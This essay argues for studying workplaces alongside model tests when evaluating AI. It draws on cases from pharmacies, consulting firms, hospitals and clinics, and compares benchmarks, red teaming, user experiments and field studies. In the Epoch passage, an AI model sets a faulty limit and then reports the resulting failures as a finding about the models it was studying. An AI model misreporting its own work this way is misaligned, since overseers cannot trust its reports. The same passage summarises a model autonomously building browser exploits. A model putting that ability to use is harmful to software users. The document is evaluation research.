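# Studying workplaces as well as models: contextual inquiry of organisational policy and work practice as a complement to pre-deployment AI evaluation

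## What model tests measure and what a workplace study adds

Contextual inquiry is the study of a computer system together with the people who use it, the policies that govern their work and the support they get. In this sense the term belongs to social informatics, the study of how people in particular institutions and cultures design and use information technologies, and with what consequences. Contextual inquiry complements the tests that companies run on AI models before release. A model can pass those tests and still do damage in a workplace because managers press staff to agree with it, nobody has trained staff to check it, or the written rules do not fit the job.

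The developer is the organisation that builds the model or product, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. Deployment harm is harm that arises when the model or product is used in a real setting, whatever part of the setting causes it. The cause could be a wrong answer from the model or a staffing cut that leaves nobody to catch the wrong answer.

### Capability evaluation and the two meanings of "pre-deployment"

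A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to output, apart from any particular workplace. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can spot dangerous combinations of drugs. The developer assembles 1,000 prescriptions, of which 200 contain a combination that pharmacists agree is dangerous, and runs the model on all of them. The model flags 190 of the 200 dangerous prescriptions (95%) and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 safe ones (5%). The developer can report these rates and compare them with the next model's results on the same test.

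If the model is used in a hospital pharmacy where only five in every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, it will catch nearly all of those but also flag about 50 of the 995 safe ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms will be false. The model is as accurate as before, and anyone who knew the hospital's rate of dangerous prescriptions could have calculated the share of false alarms without visiting the pharmacy. It is harder to predict how the pharmacists will respond. They may check every alarm, or they may learn to dismiss alarms unread because their manager counts prescriptions filled per hour. A worker's decision to go against the system's recommendation is called an override, and the developer's test can't record any because no pharmacists take part in it.

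"Pre-deployment" evaluation can mean evaluation before a developer releases a model or before an organisation starts to use it. These may be months or years apart. Before release, there is often no workplace to study. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) repeats an observation by Irene Solaiman and colleagues that generative models are very hard to evaluate because they have no predefined application or sector. Before an organisation first uses a system, however, the workplace already exists, and a researcher can study its habits, targets and shortages.

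### What belongs to the system

Rob Kling, an information scientist at Indiana University and an early champion of social informatics, defined the field in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* (1999) as "the interdisciplinary study of the design, uses and consequences of information technologies", with attention to how the technologies interact with institutions and cultures. Like urban studies and gerontology, the field is held together by a topic rather than a family of methods, so "the social informatics method" is shorthand. Kling lists several ways of learning about users, including workplace ethnography, focus groups and giving users a place on the design team. These differ a good deal in how much they reveal and how much power they give users.

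The object of study is a socio-technical system, which Kling divides into six kinds of interdependent parts. The right-hand column shows these parts in the imaginary pharmacy.

| Part | What it includes | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Users and others, in their roles and relationships | Pharmacists, prescribing doctors, the pharmacy manager |
| Hardware | Computers, peripherals, telecommunications equipment | The terminals at the counter |
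| Software | Operating systems, utilities, application programs | The model and the screen that displays its alarms |
| Techniques | Management science models, voting schemes | The formula that sets how risky a combination must be to trigger an alarm |
| Support resources | Training, support and help | A training session, and someone to call when an alarm looks wrong |
| Information structures | Content, and the rules and norms for using it | Patient records, and the rule on who may dismiss an alarm |

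The drug test covers the model and perhaps the alarm formula. Both are material properties of the technical system, a category that covers its model, interface, speed, data and hardware. Organisational policy includes the rules in the last row and the targets and incentives, written or unwritten, that govern how staff use the system. Support resources, read broadly, include staffing, time, equipment and channels for reporting problems as well as training.

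Work practice is what people actually do to get a job done, which can differ from the written procedure. Kling gives an example from American air traffic control, which the journalist Gary Stix described in 1994. Controllers watched their screens but also tracked each aircraft on a small strip of paper, which they handed to a colleague when the aircraft crossed into that colleague's airspace. In 1993 IBM tried to automate the strips with a database of 65 fields, a large number for people directing aircraft in real time. The aviation authority later abandoned the project at a cost of several hundred million dollars. The example does not prove that the project failed because of the strips alone, but a list of the old system's functions would have shown little of how controllers used the strips.

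"Contextual inquiry" has two senses. For Kling, it is a way of framing questions. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had asked whether computers would improve or degrade work, and whether they would centralise or decentralise organisations. Kling (2000) recalled in *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change* that the answer was sometimes one and sometimes the other. Clerks fared worse on average than professionals, yet secretaries sometimes gained more than the workers, mostly women, who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks and insurance companies. It was therefore better to ask when a system has a particular effect, for whom, and under what conditions.

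In software design, "contextual inquiry" refers instead to a technique that Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt set out in *Contextual Design* (1998). A designer goes to where people work, watches them do the job and asks them about it while they work. The technique is a good way to answer Kling's conditional questions, but a researcher can also answer them from interviews and payroll records, and a designer may use the technique only to decide where to put a button.

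### The Lotus Notes case

In 1989 the consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, an early collaboration program with email, discussion boards and shared databases. Consultants in Boston and Toronto often worked on similar problems but had no easy way to share what they had learned. The firm's head of information systems expected Notes to change that, and thought it was so powerful that people hardly needed to be shown how to use it.

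In *Learning from Notes* (1992), Wanda Orlikowski of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied what happened when one large office adopted Notes. She calls the firm "Alpha"; its real name and the cost figures below come from Kling. The fieldwork ran from February to June 1991 and comprised 91 interviews of about an hour each, a review of office documents, and observation of meetings, work sessions and training classes. It began before the office had installed Notes, so for the deployer it was partly a pre-deployment study, although the developer had released the product well before. The firm had done little evaluation. Its information chief told Orlikowski that the strategy was to spread Notes fast, with "no prototypes, no pilots, no lengthy technical evaluation".

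The office took to electronic mail quickly. It did not take to sharing expertise, which was the reason for the purchase, and the way the firm paid and promoted people explains much of this. Price Waterhouse valued its junior consultants by the hours they could charge to clients. It also reviewed them every two years for promotion or dismissal, and at the major firms about half lost their jobs at each of the early reviews. Learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours. Clients paid about $150 for an hour of a consultant's time, and the firm had set up no account to which consultants could charge their training. The sum, as Kling works it out, is short:

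- 20 hours × $150 = $3,000
- 30 hours × $150 = $4,500

Each junior consultant therefore had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for lessons in a program whose value nobody had yet demonstrated, or learn it in the evenings. One of the managers and senior consultants Orlikowski interviewed spoke of fifteen hours over a year, which still comes to $2,250 at the same rate, and did not intend to give up the time.

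Limited training was another obstacle. The office offered a videotape, a workbook and up to four hours of classes, which taught the basic functions but not what a group might do with them. Some staff thought Notes was a new version of a spreadsheet. There were also no rules on confidentiality, the quality of entries or who could read what, so senior people worried about leaks, and others worried that a distant colleague would rely on a memo they had since withdrawn. Consultants competing for a few promotions also had good reason to keep their expertise to themselves.

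The most telling evidence is that other people in the same firm used the same software differently. The technical staff, who had neither hourly billing nor promotion-or-dismissal reviews, used Notes to exchange technical knowledge. Kling adds that tax specialists in Washington broadcast their advice through Notes partly to show the rest of the firm their value. Partners, whose jobs were secure, used Notes more than their juniors did, though one would expect the reverse if use depended on youth and ease with computers. These comparisons are not an experiment. Technical staff also tend to like new software, which could explain their use of Notes, and Orlikowski warned that the findings came from the first months in one office and might change with time.

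A rival firm, Ernst & Young, used the same product differently. It set up a Center for Business Knowledge and, by 1997, had 22 networks of consultants, each specialising in an industry, a technology or a type of reform. Every network had a half-time person assigned to write up lessons from projects, prompt colleagues to add their own, and prune the databases. Ernst & Young therefore paid for work that Price Waterhouse had expected consultants to do unpaid. The comparison is only suggestive, because six years separate the two accounts and Kling gives no usage figures for either firm.

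A technical test of Notes could have confirmed that messages arrived, databases stayed synchronised and searches returned the right documents. A usability test with real consultants might also have measured the 20 to 30 hours they needed to learn it. But those hours were prohibitive only because of a billing policy, and no examination of the software could have revealed that policy. A trial with the wrong people would have been worse than no trial, since the information technology staff, who were the first group to try Notes, liked it.

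The firm lost money and a chance to pool its knowledge through Notes, but no one was physically harmed. The case is relevant to AI because the same arrangement can be dangerous when the unpaid task is checking. A pharmacist whose target leaves no time to look into an alarm is in much the same position as a consultant with no account to charge for training time, except that a patient bears the consequences.

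Some broader evidence suggests that organisation matters this much. Kling cites an estimate by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt that heavily computerised firms with unsuitable organisational practices lagged 10% behind those with suitable ones. Such firm-level data show that these practices matter on average, but a manager cannot use them to identify which rule to change.

### Two models of computing

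*The Web of Computing* (Kling and Scacchi, 1982) describes two ways of analysing a computer system. In one, the "discrete-entity" model, the system is a piece of equipment or a program with its own identifiable benefits, costs and skill requirements. Analysts who use this model accept that the system needs trained staff and sound procedures, but they treat these as a separate matter and assume that the organisation can supply them. They also rely on official goals, written procedures and the system's listed features to predict what will happen.

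In a "web" model the system is part of a larger social arrangement. Its costs and benefits are only partly identifiable and depend on other systems and on how people divide the work. Support is scarce, and other departments or outside firms control some of it. Official goals, written procedures and listed features are only a "fair-to-poor guide" to what goes on.

Kling and Scacchi illustrate the difference with a planner who has to predict the effect of a new freeway from a city through its suburbs to a rural resort. With a discrete-entity model, the planner takes the number of trips as fixed, adds the new capacity and concludes that congestion will fall. With a web model, the planner looks at how drivers responded to earlier roads, allows for the extra trips that a faster route attracts, and may conclude that rush-hour journeys will take about as long as before. The first forecast can be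 wrong even if the planner estimated the freeway's capacity correctly. A capability evaluation can likewise be accurate and still mislead someone who reads it as a forecast of results.

The result of an evaluation also depends on when it is done. Kling and Scacchi illustrate this with Audiola, a fictional manufacturer based on several organisations they had investigated. Audiola installs a stock-control program in 1975. Within a year the accuracy of its inventory records rises from 80% to 94%, the value of stock on hand falls by 20%, and the program has paid for itself. By 1979 the staff who understood it have left for better jobs. Overworked buyers put off updating delivery times, and production controllers schedule work by hand because the reports no longer match the shop floor. An evaluation after one year would have recorded a success. Kling and Scacchi acknowledge that a composite story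 proves nothing, but it shows how a system can decline with no fault in the original software.

Web analysis takes far more data and effort than the discrete-entity approach, which is simple and sometimes good enough, as when a person balances a chequebook with a pocket calculator. Kling and Scacchi recommend web models for systems that depend on close cooperation among several groups, where they think the simpler approach tends to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the time and cost. They did not test the two models against each other, and they acknowledge using the discrete-entity model as a foil.

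A workplace study needs a boundary, or a study of one pharmacy could swell into a study of the health service. Kling (1993), in *Behind the Terminal*, gives a rule for drawing it. A person, a piece of equipment, a place or a period belongs in the study if the users depend on it, if they take it into account when they act, or if it constrains them, whether they know it or not. In the pharmacy, this includes the doctors who write the prescriptions, an auditor whose visits the pharmacists prepare for, and a supplier whose contract fixes the alarm threshold. It excludes "advanced industrial societies since 1900", Kling's example of a context too wide to explain anything. Applying the rule still takes judgement, since almost everyone depends on the electricity supply. A further test that helps is to include a resource if improving it would clearly improve the service, or if its failure would make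 the service worse.

By that test, training nearly always qualifies, and organisations commonly spend too little on it. Kling estimated that learning a personal computer's operating system and the formatting functions of a complex word processor took 15 to 50 hours, and observed that managers usually underestimated how long such learning takes. In one university office that Andrew Clement studied, some secretaries found out that they were getting computers only when the machines arrived.

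### Three layers of evaluation

Laura Weidinger and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023, when they proposed that evaluators look at generative AI in three layers. The capability layer covers the technical components in isolation, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on the wider structures around it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) describes these effects as social, economic and environmental, including some that appear only at scale. The test of the drug checker on 1,000 prescriptions belongs to the capability layer. A study of human interaction would measure whether pharmacists catch more dangerous combinations with the tool than without it, and a study of systemic impact would examine whether hospitals everywhere come to employ fewer pharmacists and how that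 affects patients.

Contextual inquiry falls mainly in the human interaction layer, because most of its evidence concerns people using a system. The billing policy at Price Waterhouse, however, was not part of anyone's interaction with Notes, and it kept many consultants from using it at all. Nor was the policy systemic in the sense of the examples that Gandhi and colleagues quote from Weidinger's team, which are society, the economy and the natural environment. Contextual inquiry is most useful at the scale of an employer, between the individual user and the economy, and it extends into the systemic layer when it follows effects on staffing, skills or the division of labour.

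Research labelled "human interaction" need not involve a workplace, or even a user. Xu and colleagues include research on bias, fairness and interpretability under that label, much of which needs only a model and a dataset. Laboratory experiments with volunteers also fall under it. A deployer who hears that a developer has evaluated human interaction should therefore ask who took part, what job they were doing and whose rules they worked under.

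Weidinger and colleagues found that evaluations beyond the capability layer were rare, and called the shortage a "context gap". Gandhi and colleagues see this gap as one reason why capability evaluations before release have limited power to predict risk, which also depends on the scale of deployment and on how a model's abilities combine with its users and surroundings. They propose country-level indicators, such as patch adoption rates and stocks of medical countermeasures. These can inform national planning but are too coarse to detect a missing training account in one firm. Workplace studies have limits too. Watching pharmacists use a drug checker for a year would not reveal whether the underlying model could help someone make a chemical weapon, and a capability evaluation is the right place to start on that question.

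## Deciding which questions need a field study

Most questions about an AI system are harder to match to a method than the one about chemical weapons. A field study takes a researcher weeks or months and uses busy employees' time, so anyone planning one should first check whether a less demanding method would answer the question.

### Two organisations, one model

Imagining two organisations that use the same model for the same job is often enough to show whether a question needs a field study. If only one of them would suffer the harm being studied, a test of the model alone cannot find it.

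A test run on a model alone gives a single result. If using the model causes a lot of harm in one organisation and none in another, that result cannot correctly forecast both. Suppose two hospitals use the same drug checker, and it flags 95% of dangerous combinations in both. Hospital A counts the prescriptions its pharmacists fill per hour, while hospital B gives its pharmacists time to look into every alarm. More of the dangerous combinations may reach patients in hospital A.

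Systems count as "the same model" only if they also have the same settings. A deployer that moves the alarm threshold or adds its own standing instructions to a chatbot has changed the system's material properties, and a test of the system as configured would detect the difference.

A difference between organisations does not always call for a visit, either. The drug checker flags 95% of dangerous prescriptions and 5% of safe ones, so most of its alarms are false where dangerous prescriptions are rare. At a hospital where 50 in 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, only half the alarms are false, because it raises an average of 47.5 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones. The same model works better for that hospital, and an evaluator can establish this from its prescription records.

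Once the thought experiment suggests that the organisation makes the difference, the evaluator still has to ask where evidence of that difference would appear. It may appear in records the organisation already keeps, in its written rules, or when ordinary people try the system in a laboratory. A field study is justified when the evidence appears only in what people do and tell each other at work. The table applies this reasoning to six harms.

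| Harm | Would a second organisation with the same model escape it? | Cheapest method likely to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses a dangerous combination of drugs | No | Benchmark |
| A user talks the model into explaining how to forge a prescription | Only if it adds safeguards of its own | Red teaming |
| People receive sound advice from the model and still reach the wrong conclusion | Probably not, if its users are similar | Experiment with users |
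| The model's reports fall below the standard the employer expects | Yes, if it expects less | Test built from the employer's own tasks |
| The model gives patients from one group lower priority than equally sick patients from another | Perhaps, if its patients differ | Analysis of records |
| Pharmacists dismiss alarms unread because their manager counts prescriptions | Yes | Field study |

The question in the last row needs a field study, even though a computer log might easily show that pharmacists close most alarms within two seconds. The log would look the same whether the pharmacists were rushing to meet a target, had learned that most alarms were false, or had already settled the matter with the doctor by telephone. Each explanation calls for a different remedy (a lower target, a better threshold, or nothing), and someone has to go and see which is true.

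Which method is cheapest also depends on who is doing the research. A hospital can analyse its own records using only an analyst's time, whereas an outside researcher may spend a year negotiating for the same data. The thought experiment also shows only what a model test could find in principle. A developer can still miss a harm that both organisations would suffer by never thinking to test for it.

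### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, like the 1,000 prescriptions in the drug test. It is easy to repeat and lets a buyer compare models on equal terms. Recent benchmarks also measure much more than whether answers are correct. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how chatbots affect their users' wellbeing. One model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another model judges the transcript. Under one criterion, on learning, the chatbot does well if it guides a student towards a solution and badly if it completes the exercise without teaching anything.

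Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. The scenarios include adversarial goals and the simulated users put the model under pressure, so the second figure does not mean that chatbots harm ordinary users about half the time. The scoring is reasonably sound, since a majority of human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

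ImpactBench lets developers look for a wider range of harms before release, but it scores the model's conduct. Whether that conduct hurts anyone has to be inferred from earlier research on people. The same chatbot would get the same score at a school where teachers ask pupils to explain their homework and at one where nobody checks it, although pupils at the second school are at greater risk of harm.

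Benchmarks also vary in quality. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, of which only 16.0% included any statistical testing and 21.7% did not define what they were meant to measure. A deployer should therefore check for that definition before relying on a benchmark's score.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Red teamers can adapt to what the system does, so they find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible but shows little about how often it would occur in normal use. Red teaming also shows little about how an overworked pharmacist might unintentionally cause harm by accepting a wrong answer from the system.

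### Experiments with users

User experiments measure how well people do when they use a system. In a large one, reported in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally turn to at home. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

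The transcripts show that participants left out important details and did not always use the chatbot's correct suggestions, which partly explains the result. The models date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions, but a test of medical knowledge alone would miss this problem regardless of when the model was released.

Expertise does not necessarily close the gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh and colleagues from the same period, assigned 50 physicians at random to work on written cases with or without GPT-4, in addition to their usual reference sources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, sets out the scores:

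- physicians with GPT-4: median 76%
- physicians without it: median 74%
- GPT-4 alone: median 92%

The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

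Other experiments have had better results. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems competed at question answering. People alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right. Someone who knew in advance which AI system on the team was best for each question, and always used its answer, would have got about three quarters right. The teams got 81.7% right. People seldom overruled the AI systems outright, and only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses. Most of the gain came from participants who had started with a wrong answer and recognised a better one.

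*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment in radiology, found that the format of a model's advice also had a large effect on how often physicians reached the right diagnosis. Compared with physicians who had no advice, those who saw the model's standard output scored 5.0 points higher and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance. An evaluator who tests one screen layout should therefore be careful about applying the results to another.

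*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a theory of why the results differ so much. In its mathematical model, the value of AI help depends on how accurate the AI is, how far its evidence overlaps with the person's, and how the person combines the two. For example, a pharmacist and an AI checker may have read the same patient record. If both think a drug combination is safe, the pharmacist has learned little from the agreement but may feel twice as sure. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the AI than alone. When people combine it badly, the team, the unaided person or the AI alone may do best, depending on accuracy and overlap. Fitted to data, the theory places GPT-4o where the AI alone does best, and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b on the border between that situation and the one where the team does best.

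If this is right, the same model could help in one workplace and hinder in another simply because the workers know different things. A pharmacist who talks to patients at the counter has evidence the checker lacks, while one who fills prescriptions in a warehouse may have none.

Volunteers in an experiment usually don't have a manager, a queue of customers or an upcoming appraisal. A researcher could easily add such pressures, for example by giving half the participants a target for prescriptions per hour and comparing how many dangerous ones each group lets through. But the researcher would need to know beforehand that the target mattered, and people often find that out through fieldwork. The experiment can then measure the size of the effect far better than observation could.

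### Tests built from an organisation's own tasks

An employer can also test a model on the employer's own work and mark the result as it would mark an employee's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, did this in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of an employee's requirements that the output met, and 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

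A score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work. A hurried reader could also miss the errors. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. However, Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

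The results are most useful when compared with Epoch's benchmark index, a combined score drawn from many benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the two leaders had the same average on the work tasks, but the index gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being the more capable. In November their successors roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models Hong tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

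The index gave firms effectively no basis for choosing between the two November models, but a firm with work like Epoch's had good reason to prefer one of them. Eleven tasks make a small sample, and Epoch's staff do an unusual job, so a firm that mostly needs computer code could find a different gap between the models, or none. Other firms can reuse the method more readily than the numbers, though it is slower than running a benchmark because people have to mark the output by hand.

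Tests built from an employer's own tasks apply its standards but don't reproduce its normal working conditions. Epoch's graders knew they were marking a test and had a list of requirements, so their grades could not show whether an editor with an hour to deadline would have noticed the 22% of runs that failed. Finding that out would require watching the editor work or adding known errors to the editor's normal work.

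### Desk analysis and incident databases

Desk analysis means working out likely harms from documents and earlier research, without running the system or visiting anyone. In the Lotus Notes case, it could have revealed the cost of training before the firm bought the software, but it would have been unlikely to reveal the consultants' reluctance to share what they knew.

A structured checklist helps with the first kind of discovery. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (Gausen, Mitra and Lindley, 2024) provides one for AI systems that, somewhat like Notes, collect an organisation's knowledge and present it to staff. The framework has three parts. Consequences are four broad, morally important changes: commodification, appropriation, concentration of power and marginalisation. Mechanisms are the specific things a system does that cause a consequence.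 Risks are the ways workers could lose value, power or wellbeing as a result.

Suppose a company installs a tool that finds in-house experts by counting how many documents each person has written on a subject. The count is the mechanism, and Gausen and colleagues use it as an example of workers being steered towards a number instead of the work itself. The consequence is commodification, because the tool treats documents as largely interchangeable. A plausible risk is that an engineer who solves problems by talking to colleagues is overlooked and loses standing. Identifying the mechanism makes the framework practical, because a manager who can do little about "commodification" can still ask the supplier to change the count.

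Gausen and colleagues drew the framework from published literature and refined it in two workshops with technology researchers and developers who were their own colleagues. They did not test it against what later happened in a workplace. It covers only office-based knowledge workers, and deliberately excludes system failures because it concerns harms from systems that work as intended. It gives field researchers a good list of things to look for, but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

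Incident databases record harms that have already happened. They are free to search and can show that a worry has a precedent. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how well two of them cover workers. One, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to group news reports into incidents and classify them. For the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, it listed 600 incidents that affected workers, but it classed 35% of these as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents.

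The second, the AI Incident Database, relies on reports from the public. It had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents by keyword, read the results and found 57 that concerned labour. All six incidents found with "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 found with "compensation" were, because that word also appears in stories about payments to consumers.

Both databases depend heavily on the news, and journalists do not cover workplaces evenly. Hollywood strikes over AI attracted many reports, regardless of how exposed other industries were. A pharmacist who dismisses an alarm does not make the news unless a patient dies and somebody traces the death to that decision. Ledford concluded that the databases do not portray risks to workers well enough to support policy. They also do not record the occasions when people used the same systems without trouble, so nobody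 can calculate an incident rate from them.

The databases are still worth an hour at the start of a study. The incidents Ledford collected include automated staffing decisions at an airline and a car factory, where problems grew worse because workers couldn't override the system and managers understood it poorly. Researchers studying another workplace could ask whether workers can override its system and how well managers understand it.

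### NIST's combined programme

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that tries to combine several of these methods. ARIA examines one application at three levels. Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims. Red teamers then try to break its safeguards, and in field testing ordinary people use it much as they would at home.

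The pilot offered developers three scenarios. In one, an application had to discuss television programmes without revealing the plot. The spoilers represented any information that a system should withhold. The other two scenarios covered meal planning and travel advice. NIST also designed the Contextual Robustness Index for the pilot. It measures more than accuracy, drawing on assessors' judgements of the conversations and testers' own reports.

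Testing one application at all three levels is more informative than comparing separate studies because differences in the results cannot be due to a different model or task. This would apply, for example, if the application protected secret information in model testing but revealed it in casual conversation. However, NIST's "field testing" was not a workplace study, since the testers in these scenarios had no employer, no colleagues and no rules beyond the test instructions. By the two-organisation test, ARIA can find harms that typical users would meet anywhere, but not those that come from a particular hospital's targets.

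### Harms that fieldwork misses

Fieldwork can also miss serious faults, as two well-known cases from American health care show. In both, researchers found the fault in an older statistical model by analysing records.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that patients who cost more are sicker. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill. The algorithm could therefore predict costs accurately for both groups and still underestimate how ill the Black patients were.

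Obermeyer's team compared the scores with patients' medical records and found that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An observer would very likely have missed this bias. A nurse in the programme meets the patients selected by the algorithm, who are indeed ill, but not those it wrongly left out. Each of their scores looks reasonable on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares the health of thousands of patients with equal scores. Desk analysis might have raised the suspicion, since a sceptical reader could have asked why a tool for finding sick people had been built to predict costs. After the study, the developer confirmed the result on its own national data. Working with Obermeyer's team, it found that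 predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

The second case is a model that Epic supplied with its electronic patient record software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with what later happened in 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

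An observer on the ward would soon have heard about the false alarms, because nurses who answer eight alerts to find one case of sepsis are likely to complain. The missed cases would have been harder to notice. Nothing happens on the screen when the model fails to raise an alert, and when the patient deteriorates, staff treat the sepsis as they would have done anyway. A hospital that relied on interviews could have concluded that the model was too sensitive, raised its alert threshold, and missed still more patients.

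In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. That advice fits the result of the two-organisation test, because the model had performed much worse in Michigan than in the developer's figures. The harm depended on each hospital's patients and data, so analysing the records was still the easiest way to find it.

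Field studies are poorly suited to rare failures because an observer who stays for two weeks will probably miss an error that occurs once a year. Deliberate misuse is even harder to observe. An employee will not use a company chatbot to draft false invoices while a researcher sits beside them, and someone outside the company who does the same is not at the site. Logs and red teaming are better sources of evidence.

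Dangerous capabilities may never appear in ordinary work, because no one there has a reason to use them. Software companies often publish a security fix before it has reached everyone's computer, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch's researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, could exploit that delay. The model worked offline and without human help, and it built functioning attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they thought better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. An observer in an office that used GLM 5.3 only to write reports would see no sign of this ability.

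## Choosing when and where to study, and getting access

Field studies are hard to time because before a system is in use there is no practice with it to observe, and afterwards it may already have done harm. By then the organisation has also signed a contract, reassigned staff and formed habits, all of which are hard to undo. Researchers can partly solve this by visiting at more than one of four stages: before the system arrives, while it runs silently, during a limited pilot, and after rollout.

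### Four moments for a study

Researchers can study the existing work as soon as an organisation considers buying a system. In the imaginary pharmacy, a researcher would watch how pharmacists spot dangerous combinations now, when they telephone a doctor, and what they skip when the queue grows. This provides a baseline but cannot show how pharmacists will respond to the alarms, and their own predictions are a weak guide. Managers have the most freedom at this point because they can still lower a target, write training into the contract or decide not to buy. Scanzera, Beversluis and colleagues (2023) used human-centred design at this stage to plan a programme of eye tests, described in *Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program*.

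In silent running, the system processes real cases but staff do not see its output. Evaluators can compare its answers with the decisions staff make unaided, and learn how well it works with local patients and equipment. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) did something similar in northern India, described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The team tested three commercial products designed to detect it in eye photographs, using photographs of 250 patients, without changing anyone's routine care. Human graders found the disease in 27.5% of the eyes they could grade, while one product reported it in 89.2% of all the eyes.

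A deployer who learns this during silent running can still switch suppliers, and a developer can correct the fault. But staff don't see the recommendations, so researchers cannot observe when staff would override them. Silent running also needs a rule for emergencies. If the pharmacy's hidden checker flags a lethal combination that the pharmacist has missed, somebody must have the authority to step in, even though this spoils the comparison.

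A limited pilot shows the output to a few staff, so a researcher can observe real responses while any harm is confined to a few sites. Duggal's team piloted the best of the three products for two weeks at two hospitals, which led them to improve the internet connection, speed up the results and move the data to a government server. Both the deployer and the developer can make such changes before most staff or patients encounter the system. However, pilots tend to make a system look better than it is, because the first users are often enthusiasts, as at Price Waterhouse, and get more help than later users will.

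After rollout, a researcher can watch ordinary staff use the system under ordinary conditions, with enough cases to count the less common problems, but the timing of the visit matters. When Duggal's team introduced the chosen product at a community health centre, the product's judgements of photograph quality at first agreed with human graders' no better than chance. Four and a half months later the agreement score had reached 0.74 (1 is perfect), which the team attributed to the optometrist taking better photographs. A researcher who visited only in the first month would have reached a much more negative conclusion. Managers can still change targets and staffing after rollout, and a regulator or health ministry can sometimes insist that they do, but the developer may already be selling a different version.

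### Google's eye-disease detector in 11 Thai clinics

Google studied its own retinopathy detector in Thailand by observing the existing work and running a pilot. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok, for 4.5 million people with diabetes. The health ministry initially aimed to screen at least 60% of people with diabetes in each region, but the programme was reaching fewer than half. A model that read retinal photographs on the spot could relieve the shortage of people trained to read them.

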